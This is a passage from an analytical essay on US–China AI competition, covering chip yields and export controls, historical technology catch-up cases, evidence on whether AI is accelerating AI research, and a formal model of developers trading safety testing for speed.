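|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (good factory) | 29 of 64 | $520 | 94 of 140 | $320 |
| 0.3 (struggling factory) | 6 of 64 | $2,600 | 42 of 140 | $710 |

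The struggling factory has three times as many flaws, but its large chips cost five times as much. The factory does much better by making small chips and wiring them together in pairs. Huawei seems to have reached the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 contained two pieces of silicon of about 6.7 square centimetres each. TSMC reportedly made many of these pieces. The 2026 chip relies much more on Chinese factories, and its two pieces measure about 4 square centimetres each.

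The formula slightly underestimates the number of usable chips, because designers include spare circuits and can sell a slightly damaged chip with the bad part switched off. But it shows the limits of subsidies. A government can afford to pay $2,600 for a $520 chip, yet it still gets six chips from a wafer where TSMC would get 29, and more money won't change that until the factory's engineers find the flaws.

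### What engineers know and can't write down

Intel used to build new factories under a policy called "Copy Exactly". Its engineers reproduced the original plant down to the lengths of pipes, because nobody could be sure which details mattered. Intel needed to do this even though it owned all the documents and employed the people who had written them, so an outsider with stolen documents would be much worse off.

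Intel itself later fell behind, despite having money, experienced staff and legal access to every machine on the market. It had planned to sell chips from its 10-nanometre process in about 2016 and did not make them in quantity until 2019, by which time TSMC had overtaken it. (Names like "10-nanometre" are marketing labels for generations of chips, and no longer measure anything in particular.)

Engineers learn mostly by changing something and seeing the result, so they learn more slowly when chips take longer to make. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that a Huawei AI chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished part, compared with about three months on similar TSMC processes.

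The machines are as hard to copy as the recipes. In ASML's EUV machines, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a plasma that emits extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors, which the German company Zeiss polishes to almost atomic smoothness. ASML spent about two decades on the technology before chipmakers used it in volume in 2019. According to Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022), ASML makes only about 15 per cent of the parts itself and buys the rest, including a laser with more than 450,000 components. ASML's staff also maintain the machines in customers' factories, so anyone who stole one would soon lack spare parts and technical help.

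Wang (2023), in *China notes, July ’23*, argued that chips are harder to make than rockets because a space agency can control its whole supply chain, while a chipmaker needs suppliers and customers who are all improving at once. He thought Beijing misunderstood the chip industry if it hoped to run it like a space programme.

### The Soviet Union copies Texas Instruments

The Soviet Union tried to build a chip industry by copying foreign chips. According to Miller, a Soviet student named Boris Malin came home from Pennsylvania in the early 1960s with a Texas Instruments chip. Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, gave his engineers three months to reproduce it exactly. Copying became the policy, and the KGB supported it with a large effort to steal designs and equipment.

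A 1985 CIA study found that Soviet factories regularly produced copies of Intel and Motorola processors, but always about five years late. In that time, the Americans designed two more generations of chips. The number of transistors on a leading chip was then doubling roughly every two years, so the lag meant that the best Soviet chips had about a sixth as many as the best American ones.

In the late 1960s, the Soviet government decided to build computers compatible with IBM's System/360. The first Soviet models went into production around 1972, about seven years after IBM began delivering the originals and two years after it announced their successor.

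Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union was wrong to copy IBM's computers. Boris Malinovsky, a Soviet computer engineer who wrote a history of the field, thought the decision wrecked a strong native tradition of computer design. Sergei Lebedev, the leading designer in that tradition, had opposed the plan. N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman, who studied the programme in the 1970s, emphasized the huge library of IBM software that compatible machines could run. The Soviet Union could not have written all that software itself, so copying may have been the best choice for computer users, even though it guaranteed that Soviet manufacturers would stay behind IBM.

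Soviet chipmakers had other problems besides copying. Western governments restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to the Soviet bloc, whose own suppliers struggled to provide sufficiently pure chemicals and precise machines. Soviet chipmakers also sold mainly to the armed forces, while American chipmakers sold calculators, computers and video games by the million, which gave them money and practice.

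### How Japan and South Korea overtook the leaders

Japan also started by following American companies, but with their permission. Sony licensed the transistor from AT&T's manufacturing arm in the early 1950s for $25,000, and NEC later licensed an important production method from Fairchild, an early Silicon Valley chip company. Japanese companies could also buy American machines and sell radios and calculators to Americans.

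In the second half of the 1970s, the Japanese government organised a joint research programme for the country's biggest chipmakers. These companies had cheap loans from friendly banks and built factories on a scale that American companies found hard to match. They were also better at making the chips. Miller recounts a 1980 Hewlett-Packard test in which at most 0.02 per cent of memory chips from three Japanese companies failed in their first 1,000 hours, compared with 0.09 per cent from the best American supplier and 0.26 per cent from the worst. In 1985 Intel, which had built its early business on memory chips, stopped making them. By then the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also supplied much of the world's lithography equipment.

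Samsung, a South Korean company, entered the main memory market in 1983 and by 1993 was the world's largest maker of memory chips, ahead of its Japanese rivals. It started with a design licensed from Micron, an American company that needed cash, and hired Korean engineers who had worked in Silicon Valley. Prices collapsed soon afterwards. Samsung lost money for several years but kept building factories, which were ready when prices recovered in the late 1980s. A trade agreement between America and Japan helped by raising the price of Japanese chips. Linsu Kim's *Imitation to Innovation* (1997) describes how Samsung was about four years behind with its first chips and caught up within a decade.

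It makes sense for chipmakers to invest during a slump because a factory takes about two years to build, so a company that waits for prices to rise opens its factory too late. Investing this way requires an owner who can tolerate losses. Samsung could draw on the profits of a large family-controlled group, and a state can tolerate losses for even longer.

Memory chips were a good product for companies trying to catch up because the chips are standardised. A customer could replace a Japanese chip with a Korean one without rewriting any software, which isn't true of Nvidia's AI chips. China's leading memory company, CXMT, has followed Samsung's path, starting with technology from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009.

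Above all, Japan and South Korea caught up with America's help, which included licences, equipment, advice and access to the American market. The Soviet Union had almost none of these. China today is somewhere in between. Its companies bought foreign machines freely for years and still own them, many of its engineers trained at TSMC or Samsung, and it has a vast market at home. But it can't buy EUV machines, and foreign memory for AI chips has become both scarce and illegal for it to obtain.

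### Battleships and stealth fighters

Political scientists have had a similar debate about weapons. An old theory holds that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can use research that someone else has paid for. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this advantage has largely disappeared, because weapons have become so complex that a country needs an enormous industrial and scientific base before it can start to copy one. The paper also argues that the important knowledge is harder to obtain, since it was often held by individual engineers, whom a rival could hire, but is now spread across big organisations.

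The Gillis' two main cases are a century apart. Imperial Germany matched Britain's Dreadnought within a few years and built a fleet that worried the Royal Navy. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, even though Chinese hackers had stolen a lot of information about American aircraft. Early J-20s also flew with Russian engines. In an interview with Gady (2019), the Gillis said that espionage and reverse engineering bring much smaller gains than they used to.

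The political scientist Robert Farley objected that although China may trail America in stealth, it is ahead of every other country. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), pointing to China's long struggle with jet engines. Farley's objection is still a good one, because if complexity blocked imitation, China should have stalled at the same level as countries with similar technology and less espionage, unless it spent more than they did.

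The comparison also doesn't separate the difficulty of the technology from the ability of the country copying it. Germany in 1906 was already Britain's equal in steel and engineering, whereas China in the 1990s was a poor country, so it might have taken just as long to copy a simpler aircraft. A country that is late can also still compete. China has since built well over 200 J-20s, more than the 187 F-22s that America put into service, though America and its allies also have more than 1,000 F-35s.

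The Gillis' argument fits chipmaking better than it fits fighter jets. Slightly inferior fighters can still shoot down a better one if there are enough of them, but a slightly inferior EUV machine may not print any working chips.

### China's chips in late 2026

The figures below are mostly Epoch AI's estimates. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

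| | China | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre, best process in mass production | 113 million (SMIC) | 224 million (TSMC) |
| AI chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million (Huawei) | 5.9 million (Nvidia) |
| Their combined compute, in H100 equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes its chips without EUV machines. A teardown described in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that SMIC's latest process packs transistors more densely than before but is still well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. Epoch AI expects both SMIC and TSMC to improve, but it expects TSMC's chips to remain about twice as dense until 2030.

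Huawei's output is therefore a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. But Huawei made only about half of the 1.65 million AI chips that Chinese companies delivered in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Tom's Hardware. Even if the other companies' chips were as powerful as Huawei's, the Chinese total would still be well below a tenth of Nvidia's output.

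Analysts disagree about what limits China's chip production. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point to a shortage of advanced factories. Epoch AI points to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

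A rough calculation supports Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and called that estimate conservative. At the yield of the struggling factory in the earlier example, a wafer would produce 21 two-piece chips, so 1.5 million chips would take about 6,000 wafers a month, a tenth of that capacity. Phone processors and other companies' designs need the rest, which may be why smaller designers find that SMIC has no spare capacity. Huawei could probably get more processors if it had the memory to go with them.

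Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them, but uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. China has enough electricity for that, but software is a bigger problem. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's.

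China has made real but early progress on chipmaking machines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that China has started producing its own version of the older deep ultraviolet machines that SMIC relies on. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, has shown an EUV light source that it says has 90 per cent Chinese components and could enter mass production in three to five years. The light source produces 15 watts, according to Li (2026) in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML's early machines produced about that much in 2012. ASML took another five years to reach the 250 watts that chipmakers wanted, and two more to start volume production.

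Forecasts of when China will have a complete EUV machine vary widely. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that generated EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a commercially useful machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

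Chinese state media are more upbeat. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, reports that Huawei has brought its next AI chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. But even in an optimistic case, Huawei would remain years behind Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if China's memory production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100 equivalents that year, which is fewer than Nvidia is making now.

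### Do export controls work?

Supporters of the controls can point to these numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that competing in AI requires large numbers of good chips, and that China falls short on both quality and quantity. Chinese developers say similar things. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20 per cent, Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Lin complained that American companies were putting massive compute into research while his own side was "stretched thin".

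Opponents say that the controls have given Huawei a captive market it could never have won by itself. Nvidia had claimed 95 per cent of Chinese sales before the restrictions. By 2025, according to IDC, Nvidia had 55 per cent and Chinese companies had 41 per cent. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from China. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Ma (2026) quotes observers who think the switch to Chinese chips will continue whatever Washington does. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips also find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix.

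If the observers are right, though, the controls do less to push China toward self-sufficiency than their critics suggest. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, long before the main restrictions, and has since discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that the US was willing to let them buy. The controls probably did change how private companies behaved, since Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to put up with Huawei's software while they could get Nvidia's.

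The objection is stronger against limits on chips than against limits on machines. Selling Nvidia chips to China takes customers from Huawei. Selling EUV machines to SMIC would likewise take customers from Chinese toolmakers, but it would also let SMIC make much better AI chips within a few years, which the controls are meant to prevent.

Both sides may be right, since export controls leave China with much less compute in the late 2020s but perhaps with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Whether that is good for America depends mostly on when AGI arrives, as in Scott Alexander's account of China's strategy.

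Restricted chips also reach China despite the controls. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. If they were all H100s, that would be about a million chips, with slightly more computing power than everything Huawei is expected to make this year. Some of the evidence is public. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China, because China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it first sent them. Many of the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost around $400,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. The exact total is uncertain, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers and the 1.5-gigawatt estimate relies on private data that SemiAnalysis sells.

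### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could rent Nvidia computers in other countries instead of smuggling chips, and this was mostly legal until the Commerce Department changed the rules on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule also requires licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It tightens the checks on factories that make chips for little-known designers too. The department's export-control agency, BIS (2026), said the aim was to bring the limits on remote access into line with those on shipping chips.

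Its effects seem to have been quick. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for some data centres.

Limited access to chips may soon slow Chinese developers. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas computers entirely. It is hard to know whether this estimate is too high or too low, because Moonshot has reason to exaggerate the harm if it hopes for an exemption, but also to play it down to reassure investors.

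Less frequent releases would lengthen Moonshot's average lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. Suppose a developer is three months behind on release day and falls another month behind every month until its next release. If it releases a model every six months, it is six months behind on average. If it releases one every year, its average lag is nine months, and the lag reaches 15 months just before each new release.

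### Can a country wait for chip designs?

A country that follows in chips does save some money. ASML and its partners have already shown that light made from tin droplets works in a factory, and China doesn't need to repeat what IBM and others spent on X-ray lithography, which never caught on. But avoiding dead ends saves little compared with the cost of the factories. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States also each paid for only part of the supply chain. If China has to build all of it alone, copying could cost it more than any of them spent on inventing. In the two-firm model, neither firm would choose to follow at that price.

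China makes its own chips so that it doesn't have to depend on American permission to buy them. Wang predicted in 2023 that it would end up with "good enough" chips a few years behind the leaders, adequate for cars and factories. That forecast has held up fairly well. Such chips may not be enough for training frontier models, because a developer using four-year-old chips needs many more of them than one using the latest chips, and China doesn't have that many.

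A country can still let others find out which chip designs work, but its factories must already be making similar chips by then. Samsung bought Micron's design and then took ten years of losses and practice to catch up. If Samsung had waited for the best memory chip to appear before building a factory, the chip would have been obsolete by the time the factory opened. SMIC and CXMT are following Samsung's example, but with much more restricted access to the foreign machines and technology that helped Samsung catch up.

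## Whether a lead lasts

A lead in AI may stay at a few months or shrink, because followers copy whatever works. It may instead grow, because a developer with better AI can use it to do research faster and build the next model sooner. A follower with enough chips may match the leader's models within months, as Chinese developers have done, but that will help the follower less if the leader is speeding up.

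### Months behind and capability behind

Suppose a follower is 12 months behind the leader, and call the leader's yearly progress at today's pace one unit of capability. If both sides keep that pace, the follower will always be 12 months and one unit behind.

Now suppose the leader's pace doubles every year, so it gains one unit in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth. The follower might speed up the same way a year later, or continue at today's pace.

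| Time from now | Leader's pace constant | Leader's pace doubles, follower speeds up a year later | Leader's pace doubles, follower keeps today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 unit, 12 months | 1 unit, 12 months | 1 unit, 12 months |
| 2 years | 1 unit, 12 months | 2 units, 12 months | 2 units, 12 months |
| 3 years | 1 unit, 12 months | 4 units, 12 months | 5 units, 18 months |
| 4 years | 1 unit, 12 months | 8 units, 12 months | 12 units, 24 months |

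A follower that speeds up a year after the leader still matches each of the leader's advances within 12 months, but by the fourth year that lag amounts to a gap of eight units of capability. To stay only one unit behind, the follower would have to cut its lag to about six weeks. The lag of about three months in public models therefore can't show which picture is right, because the gap in capability can grow while the lag in months stays the same.

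Capability has no natural unit, so being eight units behind need not be eight times as bad as being one behind. The larger gap would hardly matter to people whose chatbot already answers nearly everything they ask, but it would matter a great deal if one of those units was the difference between failing to break into a network and succeeding.

The lag itself can grow only if the leader also keeps its best AI from the follower. If the leader sells that AI, the follower's engineers can use it to speed up their own research too.

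### When faster research sustains itself

AI can speed up research without starting a process that feeds itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of compute. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms sooner. Working against this, good ideas may get harder to find. The acceleration sustains itself if

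r × h × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, h is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1 per cent, and c is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put c at about 6.5, using a scale on which capability multiplies by about 2.7 with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is Epoch AI's combined score from many tests.

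So h, the gain in research productivity from one more point on the index, has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of the help they get that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. That makes the product of the three numbers about 0.6, and it needs to be above 1. They consider the estimate very rough and think the gain per point has been rising.

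The same threshold determines whether the capability gap from being a year behind grows or shrinks over time, provided the follower has the same staff and computers as the leader.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage free would only halve the total cost, and further progress would depend on the other stage. AI might also become much better at tasks with checkable answers, such as writing efficient code, without improving as quickly at the work that makes up most of the economy.

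### The evidence from 2026

Google DeepMind published the evidence that casts the most doubt on whether AI speeds up AI development. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

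A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement. He called it a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts can be true, because the index measures how good the models are, while Kavukcuoglu was describing how his staff build them. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be a major reason progress has stayed on its old trend instead of slowing. An executive's view of the causes is also weaker evidence than an index.

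OpenAI's evidence points the other way. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a typical new model gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

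The loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had much more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Since the loss didn't capture most of the progress in those years, it could also exaggerate the progress made since.

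The loss broke its trend, but broader measures, ECI and another capability index, did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December, as a hypothesis, that this may be because models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation for the fall in loss. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. On this account, OpenAI released two years of accumulated research at once around March 2026 and could then quickly use computing power it had already built up, so the steep fall is mostly OpenAI catching up with where it should have been. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but it fits the timing. If it is right, the fall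 should soon slow down, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would keep the loss falling quickly.

In the most direct study of AI speeding up AI research, METR's staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October, examining internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

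METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks its rivals could still catch up by learning what it knows.

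The acceleration in AI development is much clearer when the data include unreleased internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the same pace as before.

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that help from AI explains the change. The comment compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress on ECI. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and it pulled ahead. Anthropic's pace did not double until late 2025, and it then caught up. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so perhaps both companies benefited from the same method, large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. Epoch AI's *Have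 AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first part of this explanation, since it found that progress sped up on three of its four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived.

If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling at Anthropic is an example of a lead fading. OpenAI found a better method, improved at twice its old rate for about a year, and still lost its lead when another company adopted the method. METR's reading, that AI is now doing much of the work, could also be right, since the later part of Anthropic's acceleration may have a different cause from the earlier part.

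In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolates from METR's finding to conclude that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. None of the evidence establishes that it will. Google's index, OpenAI's loss and METR's study each compare one company with its own past, but a lead compounds only if the leader speeds up more than its followers do. Showing that would require repeating the same test on several companies' best models, including private ones, over a few years, and separating the effect of better AI from the effect of more chips.

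### Which technologies are races

A temporary lead might be worth having even if leads don't compound, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander doubts that it usually matters who is first. Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, and he got rich, but this did not make America dominate the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Alexander finds the same pattern in cars and computers. If AI is like these technologies, a country that comes second can take the ideas and catch up.

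He allows for three exceptions. During a war, a brief advantage in military technology can be enough. In a hard takeoff, AI passes a threshold and improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind is hopelessly outclassed overnight. And if somebody worked out how to make superintelligent AI do what people want, it would be good for the developers who cared about this to build it before those who didn't.

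Alexander also distinguishes technologies that a country either has or lacks from those that come in degrees. A country without nuclear weapons has only ordinary bombs, whereas one that is behind in stealth bombers has slightly worse aircraft. He thinks AI is more like stealth bombers unless there is a hard takeoff.

He accuses some people of inconsistency because they dismiss the dangers of superintelligence but insist that America must win the race. The race matters little if AI is an ordinary technology. If AI could improve itself overnight, nobody would have time to check that it still did what its makers wanted, so reaching that point first would hardly be a victory.

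Alexander's argument is persuasive about the two extremes, but it doesn't rule out the cases between them. In the table above, the leader's pace doubles every year, which is much slower than overnight and much faster than electricity. A developer would have months to test each model, and a one-year lead would still grow to eight years' worth of today's progress.

### The American nuclear monopoly

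The atomic bomb was the clearest case of a technology that only one country had. The American monopoly lasted from the first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Germany had surrendered before the first test, and historians still argue about whether the bomb or the Soviet declaration of war did more to make Japan surrender, so Alexander overstates the bomb's role when he credits it with winning the Second World War.

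The monopoly did little to control Soviet behaviour after that. Moscow tightened its hold on eastern Europe, communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. During the blockade America supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though the bombers were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. In 1946 America had offered to give up its bombs once an international system of control was in place, but the Soviet Union refused an arrangement that would have left America with the only bombs in the meantime.

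America also had few bombs to threaten anyone with. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had nine in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, none of them assembled. It had not yet manufactured the weapon in quantity, and its monopoly was almost over by the time it had a large stockpile.

David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concludes that America's nuclear monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to look intimidated. The monopoly also gave America and its allies some security while the American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. These gains fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

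Spies helped end the American nuclear monopoly early. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Soviet physicists were also working on their own design, which was lighter and about twice as powerful, and they tested it in 1951.

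The Soviet Union had a stolen design for the bomb, but it still had to find uranium and build reactors and chemical plants to produce the material for one. Its first production reactor started up in June 1948, and making enough plutonium for a single bomb took about another year. The need for factories limited how much time a stolen design could save, as it does with chips today.

American officials overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949, their intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. A government that planned to use its lead in AI before losing it could make the same mistake, since it would know much more about its own progress than about its rival's.

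### A head start in cryptography

America could use its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union only by threatening war or starting one. A lead in AI can also help a country defend itself, whether or not its rival gives in. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

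Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key, and a weakness is a shortcut to solving them. The companies say these shortcuts have always existed and do not immediately threaten the public. They also say the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and are not affected.

Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They are switching their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

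The lead gave two companies and one government time to prepare before anyone else knew there was a problem. It might also have given the government a way to attack. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so it could in principle use a weakness against countries that had not yet switched. Neither company has suggested that the NSA is doing this.

The value of the findings is hard to judge. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two official notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

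The head start is probably short. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third with similar models may well find them too. Rivals also know from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find, although withholding the algorithms' names makes the search harder. If Chinese developers are three to eight months behind, they could find them at about the time Anthropic and OpenAI finish switching. Hospitals, banks and small businesses that haven't replaced their systems by then would be exposed.

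Still, a lead of a few months can have a permanent benefit here, because an organisation that has switched stays protected from these weaknesses even if China catches up completely. The companies that found the weaknesses had a replacement to recommend only because researchers had developed one years earlier.

### How the strategies fare

Racing makes most sense if leads compound, because each month of delay then sets a country back further than the last. If the leader's pace doubled each year and its rival always followed three months behind, by the fourth year that gap would equal two years of progress at today's pace. Even then, the leader might be unable to coerce its rival, as America was in 1948 despite its nuclear monopoly. If leads fade, racing means repeatedly paying for discovery to gain a few months. That can be worthwhile if a country can use those months to repair its networks,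 but it is harder to justify for releasing a slightly better chatbot sooner.

A manufacturing-first strategy works well if leads fade, since the country gets good models soon enough and keeps its factories and power stations. If leads compound, the result depends on what AI gets better at. If it improves mainly at software and mathematics, factories would remain scarce and valuable, and the leader would need someone to build what its AI designed. If it improves just as quickly at running factories and building machines, the leader could erode the manufacturing country's advantage too. Chip factories are valuable either way, because AI researchers need compute for their experiments, but China's chip factories can't yet supply enough compute to match an accelerating leader.

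Following the leader is a good strategy if leads fade, except during months when the leader has a tool, like the cryptographic findings, that the follower can't defend itself against. If leads compound, the follower has to speed up its own research to stay the same number of months behind, and even then that gap puts it at a greater disadvantage every year. It would have to speed up before the evidence was clear, because the leader's acceleration might appear first in models that outsiders never see.

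## How competitive pressure changes what developers do

A developer that wants to move faster can buy more chips, look for better methods or spend less time testing its models. Testing less is the cheapest option, and a company can do it the same day. The two-firm model of copying left out the risk of testing less, but other models treat haste as a cause of accidents. In 2026 researchers had people and language models play a simple version of such a race.

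### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

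If a team wins safely, it gets a payoff of 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. A disaster leaves every team with 0. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Each team picks the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others choose.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, and a hostile team gains most from that. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. A team with many rivals therefore has less to lose by being careless. The two effects balance at a safety level of

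µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

The table shows the chance of a disaster when µ is 2, which means the most skilled team possible is 2 points ahead of the least skilled. Dropping every precaution gains a team only 1 point.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
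| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

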